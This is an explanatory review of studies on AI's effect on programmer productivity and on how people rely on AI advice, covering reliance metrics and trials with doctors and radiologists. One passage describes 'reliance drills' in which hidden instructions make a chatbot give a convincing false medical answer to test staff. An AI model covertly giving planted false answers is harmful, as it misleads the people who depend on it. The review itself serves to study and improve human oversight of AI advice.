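The first trial, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), recruited 16 programmers who had worked on large open-source projects for an average of five years. The programmers listed real tasks they wanted to do, such as fixing a bug, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on each task. They completed 246 tasks between February and June 2025, and earned $150 an hour. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed,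 although the programmers had expected AI to cut their time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%.

The programmers listed their tasks before the coin flip, so they could not save their easiest tasks for one condition. This made the comparison fair for the tasks on the list, but it would be fair for programmers' work in general only if those tasks were typical of that work.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones, who submitted more than 800 tasks. In February 2026, Becker, Rush and colleagues announced in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that they considered the new data unreliable. In a METR survey, 30% to 50% of participants said they were withholding some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One described avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take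 20 by hand.

The estimates that METR (2026) published for the two rounds are as follows.

| Group | Change in time when AI was allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, 16 programmers | 19% longer | 2% longer to 39% longer |
| Second trial, 10 of the same programmers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Second trial, 47 new programmers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

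Both newer intervals are consistent with AI making no difference. But they account only for chance variation among the tasks in the trial, and METR worries mainly about the tasks and people missing from it. More programmers than before declined to take part, because they would have had to do half their work without AI. Those who took part held back tasks on which they expected AI to help most. METR therefore thinks AI probably speeds programmers up by more than its estimates suggest, though the data are only very weak evidence of how much more.

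Some of the other problems affect the comparison even for the tasks on the list. Some programmers were less likely to finish a task if the coin flip ruled out AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Others did something else while AI agents worked, so they found it hard to report how long a task had taken. Some also said that the quality of their finished work differed with and without AI. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to do tedious work by hand. The change from 19% slower to 18% faster may reflect better tools, different tasks, or errors in the records, and it is hard to tell how much each contributed.

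### Can the missing tasks be estimated?

An outside reanalysis of METR's public data offers a partial check by dividing the second trial's tasks according to how much time the programmers predicted AI would save. AI cut the time by about 12% on tasks where the programmer had predicted a saving of at least an hour, by 5% on the rest, and by 6% overall. If AI would have saved as much time on the missing tasks as on the first group, or more, the true effect is larger than the measured one, as METR suspects.

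This evidence is fairly weak. The reanalysis gave no margins of error, and its author chose the one-hour cut-off partly because it produced a larger difference. The author also estimated a speed-up of 20%, but that figure depends on assuming that half of the tasks and programmers were missing and that AI helped them about as much as it helped the most favourable cases in the data. Nobody recorded times for the withheld tasks, so no weighting of the submitted tasks can make up for their absence. The same problem arises with the easy cases that the doctors never brought.

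Even with complete records, the result depends on which mix of tasks is used. METR (2026) illustrates this with a programmer who works eight hours a day, writing four documents and four code changes that take an hour each. AI then halves the time for a code change, so the programmer now does four documents and eight code changes a day. With AI, the old day's work would take six hours instead of eight, a productivity gain of 33%. The new day's work takes eight hours but would have taken 12 without AI, a gain of 50%. If code changes originally took five hours each and AI makes them five times as fast, the two gains become 67% and 200%, provided the programmer still splits the day evenly between documents and code changes.

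METR makes the same point about an estimate by Tamkin and McCrory, who calculated from conversations with the chatbot Claude that it raises overall productivity by about 17%. They sorted the conversations into standard categories of work and applied the time savings in each category to all the work in that category. But people are more likely to use Claude on the tasks where it saves them the most time. A fivefold saving on the paragraphs people ask it to translate may not apply to everything a translator does, just as the clinic's easy cases with an odd detail did not represent all its easy cases.

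### METR's other designs

METR listed six alternatives when it announced the change. One is to run shorter, more intensive experiments, perhaps with higher pay, so that people stick to the rules. Another is to assign each programmer to use AI on all their tasks or none. This would remove most of the reason to withhold particular tasks. But people who dislike working without AI would be even less likely to join, and the trial would need more participants to detect the same effect.

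A third approach is to give everyone the same task. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (METR, 2026) reports a pilot in which participants had eight hours of active work to make a program for training AI models run faster. METR randomly assigned them to use either Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5, both from Anthropic. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. Everyone had an AI model, so nobody had to agree to work without one, and METR chose the task, so nobody could withhold one. But the pilot compares two models on a single task, so it can't show what either model adds to a programmer's ordinary week.

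METR also proposed testing AI agents on their own, studying records of ordinary use, and asking people directly. Amy Deng of METR used 5,305 transcripts of METR staff working with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to set an upper limit on productivity gains. Such transcripts contain only work that people chose to give to the AI, whereas the second trial lost many of the tasks where AI was most useful. A researcher with both kinds of data could treat the transcript estimate as probably too high and the trial estimate as probably too low.

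Surveys can ask about all of a person's work, including the tasks they would never submit to a trial. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent said AI made them three times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on how the question was worded. These answers may be unreliable, since the programmers in the first trial were wrong even about whether AI sped them up. The survey also had a selection problem, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied.

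### Questions that people would have left unanswered

A person who consults an advisor can still choose not to answer a question. Doctors can order another test before they commit to a diagnosis, and anyone can say "I don't know". If having an advisor makes people less willing to withhold an answer, they will answer a different set of questions with the advisor than without it.

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) tested this in five experiments with 3,132 people, reported in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*. Each person was asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could decline to answer any of them. Some could consult an AI model, Step 3.5 Flash. The researchers chose questions that this model almost always got wrong.

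In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, and people with access to it declined 6%. The live model failed to respond to about a tenth of the requests, so the researchers repeated the experiment with stored answers. The rates were then 44% without AI and 3% with it.

The next three experiments also varied whether participants earned money for accuracy. Half of the participants gained 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and neither gained nor lost money if they declined to answer. In the last of these experiments, the advice appeared automatically beside each question, much like an AI summary above search results.

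| Last experiment | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advice, no money at stake | 27% | 38% | 35% |
| Advice shown, no money at stake | 7% | 92% | 1% |
| No advice, money at stake | 27% | 34% | 39% |
| Advice shown, money at stake | 14% | 79% | 7% |

With no money at stake, the advice raised the share of wrong answers by 53 percentage points. The share of declined questions fell by about 33 points, and the share of right answers fell by about 20. Some people must therefore have given up an answer that they knew or would have guessed correctly, rather than using the advice only to fill gaps in their knowledge.

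People who had the AI were also much more confident. Marcoccia and colleagues measured confidence in one experiment, on a scale from 0 to 100. When no money was at stake, people with the AI averaged 75.9 and got 10% of the questions right, while people without it averaged 29.6 and got 28% right. An evaluator who relied on users' confidence to judge this advisor would have rated it highly.

Having money at stake made people rely on the AI somewhat less. In the two experiments where people could choose whether to consult it, those with money at stake asked for advice on about 4.5 to 4.9 of the six questions, instead of 5.3 to 5.4. In all three experiments, they gave more right answers when advice was available. Money had a smaller effect on how often people declined to answer. In the first experiment, where the instructions mentioned the money only at the start, it made no clear difference.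 When a reminder appeared with every question, people with access to advice declined 7% or 8% of the time instead of 1% or 2%, still far less often than people without it. Under the payment rule, the last experiment's results work out to an average loss over six questions of about 39 cents for people who saw the advice and about 4 cents for people who did not. The 39-cent loss is large compared with the base pay of 30 pence for the whole study, but people may behave differently when a mistake could harm their health or lose them their job.

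The results also show why an evaluator should count declined questions separately. In the last experiment, people with neither advice nor money at stake were right on 27% of all the questions but on 41% of those they answered. Suppose a better advisor led such people to answer every question and get 38% right. Their right answers would rise from 27% to 38% of all questions, but their accuracy on answered questions would fall from 41% to 38%. Their wrong answers would also rise, from 38% to 62% of all questions. A single accuracy figure isn't enough to judge whether that is an improvement, because the answer depends on how much harm a wrong answer does compared with no answer.

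### What deliberately wrong advice can show

Following an advisor is usually sensible if the advisor is usually right, so ordinary studies have trouble distinguishing good judgement from blind deference. Marcoccia and colleagues separated the two by giving people wrong advice. Their experiments show that people will accept a fluent wrong answer to a question they might otherwise have declined to answer, and that even a small penalty makes some of them more careful.

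But the participants did not know the advice was wrong, and they could reasonably have expected a chatbot to know more than they did about obscure films. When the researchers put the same questions to GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all three failed on the hardest one but were often right on the others. Someone used to those models would have had some reason to accept the answers. We therefore can't use the drop in accuracy to predict what happens with a normal chatbot. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested whether people stop saying "I don't know" to the same degree when the advice is usually right. If they do, many of the extra answers would be correct.

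The stored advice was not always wrong. One of the 18 stored answers was that the turtle in the animated film *Momo* is green, which is on the researchers' list of acceptable answers, so a participant who copied it would have scored a point. This matters little for the main result, but it makes the lowest accuracy figures harder to interpret, because some of the few right answers may have come from the AI.

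People can adjust how much they rely on an advisor if they know how accurate it is. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues, 2024), participants read transcripts of a 1950s American game show in which three contestants claimed to be the same person, and guessed which one was telling the truth. They then saw an AI's guess and could switch to it. When the AI was right on only 20% of the transcripts and nobody told the participants, their final answers were right less often than their initial guesses. Telling them the AI's accuracy prevented the drop.

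The poor advisor in that experiment was the same model as the two better ones. Bhattacharya and colleagues ran GPT-4 on 132 transcripts, and it got 56% right. They then made advisors with accuracies of 20%, 40% and 60% by choosing different sets of five transcripts from its right and wrong answers. The participants' own first guesses were also worse than chance on the set where GPT-4 did worst. Those transcripts seem to have been hard for people too, so comparing the three advisors partly means comparing easier cases with harder ones.

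## How is reliance on advice measured?

In the game-show experiment by Bhattacharya and colleagues, participants made a guess, saw the AI's guess and could then change their own. Most researchers who study reliance use this procedure. Raees and Papangelis found it in 20 of the 22 experiments they reviewed.

### Answer, advice, answer again

Researchers collect a first answer before showing the advice because a match between the advice and the final decision doesn't prove that the advice had any effect. If a doctor and an advisor both diagnose pneumonia, the doctor may have followed the advice or reached the diagnosis independently. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) adds that it matters ethically whether wrong advice led a doctor to abandon a correct diagnosis or the doctor would have made the mistake anyway.

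The drawback is that giving a first answer can change the second, because people tend to stay close to an answer they have already given. This is called *anchoring*. Many real products also show their advice immediately, so their users never give a first answer.

Two experiments compared the procedures directly. In one, by Tejeda and colleagues, people classified everyday images. Schoeffer and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that people who had to answer before seeing the advice followed it less often. This brought them closer to the best rate of following it, but their final answers were less accurate. In the other, by Fogliato and colleagues, people estimated whether defendants would be arrested again, and were about equally accurate under both procedures. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, reanalysed that experiment and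 also found that answering first brought the amount of reliance closer to the ideal, but that people became slightly worse at choosing which advice to follow.

A hospital whose software shows the advice immediately should be cautious about reliance figures from experiments in which people answer before seeing the advice. It could instead run a randomised trial, but that would show only the average effect of the advice, not which decisions it changed.

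### The common measures

Suppose a doctor checks 100 scans for a tumour, answering yes or no to each, then sees an advisor's answers and decides again. The doctor's first answers are right on 60 scans and the advisor is right on 80.

| Doctor's first answer | Advice | Scans | Final answer matches the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 50 | 50 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 10 | 10 |
| Wrong | Right | 30 | 16 |
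| Right | Wrong | 10 | 4 |

The doctor ends up with 72 right answers: 50 that the doctor and the AI both got right from the start, 16 from switching to right advice, and 6 from rejecting wrong advice.

The *agreement rate* is the share of final answers that match the advice, here 80 out of 100. It overstates the advisor's influence, because 60 of those answers already matched before the doctor saw any advice. *Under what influence* (Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes an index based on how much agreement rises after people see the advice. In its four studies of 330 clinicians, agreement reached 81%, but the index never exceeded 0.27.

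The *switch rate* is the share of initial disagreements in which the person moved to the advisor's answer. It excludes cases where the two agreed from the start. The doctor initially disagreed with the advisor on 40 scans and switched on 20, so the switch rate is 50%.

For numerical answers, researchers use the *weight on advice*, which is how far the person moved towards the advice as a fraction of the distance between the first answer and the advice:

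weight on advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

A doctor who first puts a patient's risk at 20%, sees an estimate of 40% and settles on 25% has moved 5 of the 20 percentage points toward the advice, giving it a weight of 0.25. The weight is 0 if the doctor ignores the advice and 1 if the doctor adopts it. If we code the yes-or-no answers in the table as 1 and 0, each disagreement has a weight of 0 or 1, and the average weight is 50%, the same as the switch rate.

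None of these figures depends on whether the advice was right. Schemmer and colleagues proposed a pair of measures that do:

relative AI reliance = switches to right advice / cases with a wrong first answer and right advice = 16/30 = 53%

relative self-reliance = right answers kept / cases with a right first answer and wrong advice = 6/10 = 60%

The doctor switched answers in just over half of the cases where switching was needed, and kept the original answer in 60% of the cases where switching would have been a mistake. A perfect user would score 100% on both.

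These measures need a lot of data because each uses only some of the cases. The self-reliance figure comes from ten scans, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 31% to 83%. A better advisor makes fewer mistakes, which leaves fewer cases for measuring self-reliance. In an experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, Schemmer and colleagues used a model that was right 86% of the time, but they selected reviews so that half of its advice was wrong. This gave them more mistakes to study, but participants received much less accurate advice than the model would normally give.

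### Following more advice or choosing it better

Accuracy can rise just because people follow a good advisor more often. Suppose an advisor is right on 70% of yes-or-no questions and its user has no idea which answers are right. The user follows a share *A* of the advice, chosen at random, and gives the opposite answer the rest of the time. Schoeffer and colleagues show that the expected accuracy is then

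*A* × 70% + (1 − *A*) × 30%

Suppose an advisor is right on 70% of questions with two possible answers, and users can't tell its good advice from its bad. A user who follows half of the advice will be right 50% of the time, and one who follows 90% of it will be right 66% of the time. If a company added persuasive explanations that moved users from the first group to the second, their accuracy would rise by 16 points without any improvement in their ability to judge the advice, though the company could mistake the rise for one. If the advisor's accuracy then fell to 40%, users who followed 90% of its advice would be right 42% of the time, while those who followed half would still be right 50% of the time.

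Schoeffer and colleagues separate the amount of reliance from its quality by calculating the best and worst accuracy possible for a given amount. If the advisor is right on seven questions out of ten and the user follows its advice on seven, the user could get anywhere from four to ten right. Their quality score is 0 at the bottom of that range and 1 at the top.

In one example, two changes to a product both raise accuracy from 50% to 60%, but the quality score rises from 0.5 to 1 after the first change and falls from 0.5 to 0 after the second. After the first change, people follow only 30% of the advice, and all the advice they follow is right. After the second, they follow 90%, but all the advice they reject is right, so every rejection is a mistake.

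Small experiments can also make people look better at judging advice than they are. With ten questions and an advisor that is right on seven, someone who follows the advice on seven questions chosen at random has an 18% chance of scoring higher than the advisor.

The hotel-review experiment shows why relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance should be interpreted together. Each of its 199 participants judged 16 reviews, and about half of the participants saw explanations that highlighted the words the AI based its advice on.

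| | No explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Relative AI reliance (switched when the advice was right) | 30% | 39% |
| Relative self-reliance (held firm when the advice was wrong) | 72% | 69% |
| Switched when the advice was wrong | 28% | 31% |

People without explanations switched to the advice 30% of the time when it was right and 28% of the time when it was wrong, so they could hardly tell right advice from wrong. They kept their own answers against wrong advice 72% of the time because they seldom switched at all, though Schemmer and colleagues take the 72% as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice.

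With explanations, the gap between those rates grew to about 8 points. Schemmer and colleagues conclude that people didn't simply follow more advice, since self-reliance didn't fall significantly. However, the margin of error is just wide enough to include a fall as large as the rise in relative AI reliance. The explanations may have improved people's judgement, but the experiment is too small to confirm it.

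### Comparing people with an ideal decision-maker

A user may follow wrong advice because they judged it badly or because nobody could have known it was wrong. Guo and colleagues distinguish these causes by comparing the user with an ideal decision-maker who sees the same case, the user's first answer and the advice, but not the right answer. The ideal decision-maker knows how often the user and the advisor are right on cases that look like this one, and follows whichever is more likely to be right.

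Suppose that 30 of the doctor's 40 disagreements with the advisor concerned sharp scans, and the advisor was right on 27 of those. The other ten concerned blurred scans, where the advisor was right on three and the doctor on seven. The ideal decision-maker would follow the advisor on the sharp scans and the doctor on the blurred ones, and so get 34 of the disagreements right. Adding the 50 scans that both got right would bring the total to 84.

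The doctor got 72 right, 12 fewer than we would expect from the ideal decision-maker. To find out why, Guo and colleagues would ask how well that decision-maker could do if it had to follow the advisor in exactly 20 disagreements, as the doctor did. It would follow the advisor on 20 sharp scans, and we would expect it to get 76 right overall.

| Decision-maker | Right answers out of 100 |
|---|---|
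| The doctor | 72 |
| Ideal, but following the advisor as often as the doctor did | 76 |
| Someone who always follows the advisor | 80 |
| Ideal | 84 |

The doctor therefore lost eight right answers by following the advisor too seldom (*reliance loss*) and four by following it on the wrong scans (*discrimination loss*). Guo and colleagues divide each loss by the most right answers that combining doctor and advisor could add to the score of the better one alone. That maximum is 84 − 80 = 4 here, so the scaled losses are 2 and 1. The same method can use payoffs instead of right answers, which matters if missing a tumour is worse than a false alarm.

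Separating how often people follow advice from whether they follow it on the right questions can change what a designer should do. In a 2021 experiment by Bansal and colleagues, people answered questions from a law-school admission test with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. Bansal and colleagues suggested that the AI's explanations had failed to help because they made people rely on it too much. Guo and colleagues agree that people followed the AI too often, but calculate that this reduced their performance very little and that most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions. A general warning to trust the AI less would therefore have done little good, while information about the kinds of question it gets wrong might have helped.

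In Lai and Tan's earlier hotel-review experiment, the AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker would have done only slightly better than someone who always followed it. The participants' failure to beat the AI was therefore weak evidence that they used its advice badly.

### Is it fair to judge reliance by hindsight?

Guo and colleagues argue that the usual definition of appropriate reliance, following right advice and rejecting wrong advice, leads to contradictions. When people with an advisor do better than they would alone but worse than the advisor, they seem to have followed the advisor too little. But when researchers examine the individual decisions, they often find that most of the loss came from accepting wrong advice, which suggests that people followed the advisor too much.

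The doctor's results could suggest either under-reliance or over-reliance. The doctor seems to under-rely, with 72 right answers against the advisor's 80. But the doctor's final answer matched 14 of the 20 wrong pieces of advice (70%) and differed from only 14 of the 80 right ones (18%). By those rates, over-reliance looks like the bigger problem.

Scoring reliance in hindsight can also penalise good decisions. The ideal decision-maker follows the advisor on all 30 sharp scans and is wrong on three of them. It rejects the advice on all ten blurred scans, three of which the advisor got right. Its relative AI reliance is therefore 90% and its relative self-reliance 70%, although nobody with the same information could expect to do better.

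The best defence of Schemmer's measures is that they describe what happened without implying that the person could have done better. Schemmer and colleagues call a score of 100% on both measures a theoretical goal, because some of an advisor's mistakes follow no pattern that a person could spot. The measures also avoid part of the contradiction by leaving out ten of the doctor's 14 matches with wrong advice, in which the doctor had already made the same mistake. The doctor still missed 14 of 30 useful switches and made four of ten harmful ones, but the same person can do both.

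The simpler measures also need much less information. Guo's method requires knowing how often the advisor is right on similar cases, which is hard to establish when the cases are texts, because almost every text is unique. In their main reanalyses, Guo and colleagues estimated the ideal from the recorded results, which in effect gives it some of the hindsight they object to. They then grouped similar cases to avoid this problem and reached the same conclusions. Their method also assumes that the final answer will be either the person's or the advisor's, so it doesn't suit estimates that fall between the two.

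Campagner and colleagues also object that Guo's definition of appropriate reliance ignores the rejection of wrong advice. This is a fair criticism of the reliance level, which is just the switch rate, but not of the whole method, because failing to reject wrong advice increases the discrimination loss.

A hospital can use the simple counts to see how often wrong advice overturned a correct diagnosis, which matters to patients whether or not the doctor was at fault. But before it blames or retrains the doctor, it should check whether the doctor could have recognized the advice as wrong from the information available.

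### Planting wrong advice

In ordinary work, nobody records doctors' first answers, and the right answer may not be known for months. An organisation can get around this by planting advice that it knows to be wrong and checking whether people accept it. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) compares these reliance drills to the fake scam emails that companies send to test their staff. In one example, hidden instructions make a chatbot give a convincing but false answer to a question it normally gets right, about an unusual heart sound. A medical student who notices and reports the mistake passes the drill.

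Hunter and colleagues count people as over-reliant only if they follow advice on a problem they would have solved better alone. The planted mistake must therefore be one the person could reasonably catch, which answers much of the objection to hindsight.

In *Personalising AI assistance based on overreliance rate in AI-assisted decision making*, Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues (2025) tested how quickly *probe questions*, which come with wrong advice, can identify people who over-rely. Their 147 participants spent 20 minutes choosing medicines for imaginary aliens by solving logic puzzles. During the first ten minutes, every fourth puzzle was a probe. After two probes, or about six minutes, the researchers could sort people into over-reliers and others with 92% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Easy puzzles worked better as probes than hard ones, because careful people may also follow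 wrong advice when a puzzle is hard.

The 92% is less impressive than it sounds. The researchers defined over-reliers as the half of participants who most often accepted flawed advice in the first ten minutes, and that period appears to include the probes. If so, responses to the probes were partly used to predict a classification that they had helped determine. The figure also doesn't show that the same people would over-rely on another task or another day, and Swaroop and colleagues expect the tendency to vary.

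A second experiment, with 526 people, used two probes to decide how to present the advice from then on. Over-reliers who were always shown the advice first were 3 points less accurate than the AI, but hiding uncertain advice from them made them 3 points more accurate than it. Across all participants, tailoring the advice in this way brought no significant improvement. The experiment also treated the AI as uncertain exactly when its advice was wrong. Real advisors are sometimes confidently wrong, so the benefit would probably be smaller with them.

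Probes may also damage trust. Hunter and colleagues warn that staff who expect to be tricked may become anxious, start rejecting good advice, or switch to AI tools that their employer doesn't monitor. These concerns are reasonable, but Hunter and colleagues present no measurements of them, and Swaroop and colleagues did not measure whether their probes reduced trust.

A drill on real cases could also harm a patient if nobody stops the mistake in time. Hunter and colleagues suggest letting doctors suspend drills, explaining the purpose to staff afterwards, and, where the risks are too high, using a separate training environment instead. But people may be more careful in training than at work. Staff who know that some of the advice is fake also have a reason to check all of it more carefully, so their results may not show how they would behave without drills.

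### Why not just ask people whether they trust the advisor?

A questionnaire costs less to run than any of these methods, but an overall trust score doesn't measure whether people follow correct advice and reject wrong advice. Raees and Papangelis add that people may report high trust in a system just because it tends to agree with them.

In the hotel-review experiment, participants rated statements such as "In my opinion, the AI is trustworthy" on a seven-point scale. The average rating was 4.45 without explanations and 4.40 with them, but relative AI reliance rose from 30% to 39%. The questionnaire alone would not have shown this change in behaviour.

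Personality questionnaires didn't help much either. In Swaroop and colleagues' first experiment, over-reliers scored lower on a scale of how much people enjoy thinking, but in the second the difference was not statistically significant. Adding personality scores to the results of two probes didn't improve on the 92% accuracy. Questionnaires were more useful for explaining the behaviour, since over-reliers in both experiments said they had put less effort into the task.

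## Do people rely on AI advice too much or too little?

People do both, often in the same experiment. In studies, doctors given deliberately wrong advice follow enough of it to make worse decisions. When researchers test an advisor that is more accurate than its users, the users usually reject so much good advice that they end up less accurate than the advisor alone. Which mistake does more harm depends largely on how often the advice is wrong and how good people are at the task without it.

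### Doctors given wrong advice

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2026) tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course on using language models and checking their answers. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the doctors, chosen at random, could see the recommendations as the model wrote them. For the other half, the researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations.

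About 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Doctors offered the original recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those offered flawed ones scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. The adjusted difference was 18 points for the share of cases in which the doctor's first-choice diagnosis was right.

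The course did not make these doctors immune to bad advice. But every doctor in the trial had access to AI, so nobody knows how they would have done alone. Even a doctor who ignores a wrong recommendation will do worse, on average, than one who receives a correct one. The 14-point difference therefore includes both the harm of being misled and the loss of the help a correct recommendation would have given.

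In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by having doctors answer each question before they saw any advice. The advisor, CORA, is a language model that looks up medical texts and cites them. Forty-six dermatology doctors from 21 countries each answered 16 questions, and their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% after they saw CORA's answers.

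When the doctor was right and CORA was wrong, the doctor gave up the right answer in 17 of 48 cases (35%). When CORA was right and the doctor was wrong, the doctor failed to adopt the right answer in 61 of 171 cases (36%). The doctors missed more than three times as many right answers by rejecting good advice as by accepting bad advice, although the paper's title warns of "false reliance".

### Good advice left unused

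Cabitza, Campagner and Tontini (2026), in *Calibrating Reliance*, concluded that under-reliance, which they call disuse, is the bigger problem in medicine. They pooled six studies in which more than 300 medical professionals read knee scans, spinal X-rays, heart traces and endoscopy images. Participants recorded a diagnosis, saw advice from a simulated AI whose accuracy was usually about 80%, and then decided again. Their accuracy rose by 3.5 points in the pooled results, although the paper's summary gives the gain as 2 points.

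The participants' score for "appropriate reliance" was 28%, ranging from 17% to 39% across the six studies. The score is a percentage of all cases, including those where the clinician and the AI agreed from the start. When both were right, the case counts as appropriate reliance only if the clinician also became more confident. The score therefore doesn't mean that participants misused the advice in the other 72% of cases.

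This can make the score low, as it could for the doctor in the previous section, who read 100 scans, made 16 useful switches and rejected wrong advice six times. Suppose seeing the advice also raised the doctor's confidence on ten of the 50 scans that the doctor and the AI both got right, and lowered it on two of the ten that both got wrong. The score would be 34%, which Cabitza and colleagues would class as only "fair", although the doctor's final answer was right on 72 scans. Someone already certain of a right answer could not score on that case at all.

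Their other figures are better evidence of under-reliance. When the AI was right and the clinician wrong, the odds of keeping the wrong answer were roughly twice the odds of correcting it. When the clinician was right and the AI wrong, the odds of switching to the wrong answer were about a fifth of the odds of keeping the right one. These clinicians mostly kept their first answers, which protected them from bad advice but also kept them from benefiting from good advice. The procedure probably contributed, because people follow advice less often when they have to answer first.

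Good advice was also more common than bad. If a clinician is right on 70% of cases and an AI on 80%, and their mistakes are unrelated, only the AI will be right on 24 out of 100 cases and only the clinician on 14. A clinician who handled both kinds of disagreement equally well would still reject good advice more often than they accepted bad advice.

### Why radiologists gained nothing from a better AI

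Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, ran a larger experiment in which 227 professional radiologists estimated the probability of various conditions from chest X-rays. The radiologists sometimes also saw the patient's clinical history, and sometimes an AI's probability estimates. The researchers compared the radiologists' estimates with the combined opinion of five chest specialists, because many of the conditions have no definitive test.

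The AI ranked patients more accurately than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its predictions moved the radiologists' estimates about 18% closer to the AI's but did not improve their accuracy on average. The predictions improved accuracy when the AI was confident that a condition was absent and reduced it when the AI was uncertain, and these effects cancelled out.

Agarwal and colleagues explain this with a formula for how a person combines advice with their own judgement:

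log(odds with advice) = *b* × log(strength of the AI's evidence) + *d* × log(odds without advice)

The odds are the probability that the condition is present divided by the probability that it is absent. The strength of the AI's evidence is how many times more likely its prediction would be if the condition were present than if it were absent. An ideal decision-maker would have *b* = *d* = 1 and count only the evidence that the AI adds to what they already know. The radiologists gave the AI too little weight (*b* was smaller than *d*). They also treated its prediction as independent of their own reading, although both were based largely on the same X-ray.

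Suppose that 10% of patients have a certain condition. A radiologist notices a shadow, recognises it as harmless and estimates the risk at 5%. The AI detects the same shadow and estimates the risk at 50%, which is nine times the odds for an average patient. If the radiologist treated this as new evidence and gave it full weight, the estimate would rise to 32%. At half weight (*b* = 0.5), the odds would triple and the estimate would be 14%. But if the AI's estimate was based only on the shadow that the radiologist had already explained, the radiologist's estimate should have stayed at 5%. A radiologist who used half weight would have followed the AI too far in this case, even though half is too little weight in general.

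Other professionals may reject good advice for a different reason. Alex Moehring, interviewed by Krass (2025) in *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings–and How to Fix Them*, described a separate experiment in which fact-checkers sometimes overrode an AI that gave a statement a 95% chance of being true, mainly because they were overconfident in their own information. The radiologists judged the value of their own information roughly correctly but undervalued the AI's.

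### What hundreds of experiments show on average

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is the standard summary of earlier research. It covers 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. To make different tasks comparable, it uses Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than the better of the two working alone (*g* = −0.23).

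The result depended heavily on whether the AI or people were more accurate alone. The combination beat both when people were more accurate (*g* = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate (*g* = −0.54). In one set of experiments that used the same procedure for different tasks, people identified birds with 81% accuracy, the AI with 73%, and the two together with 90%. When the task was spotting fake hotel reviews, people were 55% accurate, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%.

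If a person only decides whether to accept an AI's answers, and the two together do worse than the AI alone, the person must have replaced right answers with wrong ones more often than the reverse.

Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. In *AutoAnalysis* (October 2026), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone summarized 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI. Again, people with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone or AI alone (*g* = −0.35). The second figure comes from just 171 results, because few studies had tested the AI alone. Its margin of error overlaps with that of the earlier estimate, so it doesn't show that people have become worse at using AI. AI agents did the searching and data extraction, and the researchers checked only small samples of that work.

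Trials with doctors fit this pattern. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave some doctors access to the language model GPT-4. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that the trial had 50 doctors. Those with the model scored 76% and those without it 74%, a difference that could be due to chance, while the model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. Some of the model's lead over the doctors who used it may be due to what they typed into it rather than to their rejecting its advice. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, which *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises, AI improved doctors' diagnoses whether it gave the first or second opinion, but the doctors with AI did not clearly beat the AI alone.

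Newer models have therefore not removed the shortfall. Although people gain more by following a stronger model, they also lose more each time they overrule it.

### Skill, feedback, stakes and visible errors

Experience only partly protects people from wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built up the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Wrong suggestions lowered accuracy from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

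Skilled people may resist good advice as well as bad. *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026) compares non-experts judging art with dermatology professionals. Misleading advice lowered the non-experts' accuracy by 17 points and the professionals' by 7. But when right advice could have corrected a mistake, the professionals accepted it only about 10% of the time, compared with 31% for the non-experts. The tasks differed, so expertise may not explain the whole gap. Neither group switched more readily to right advice than to wrong advice, which suggests that the professionals were more stubborn rather than better at judging the AI.

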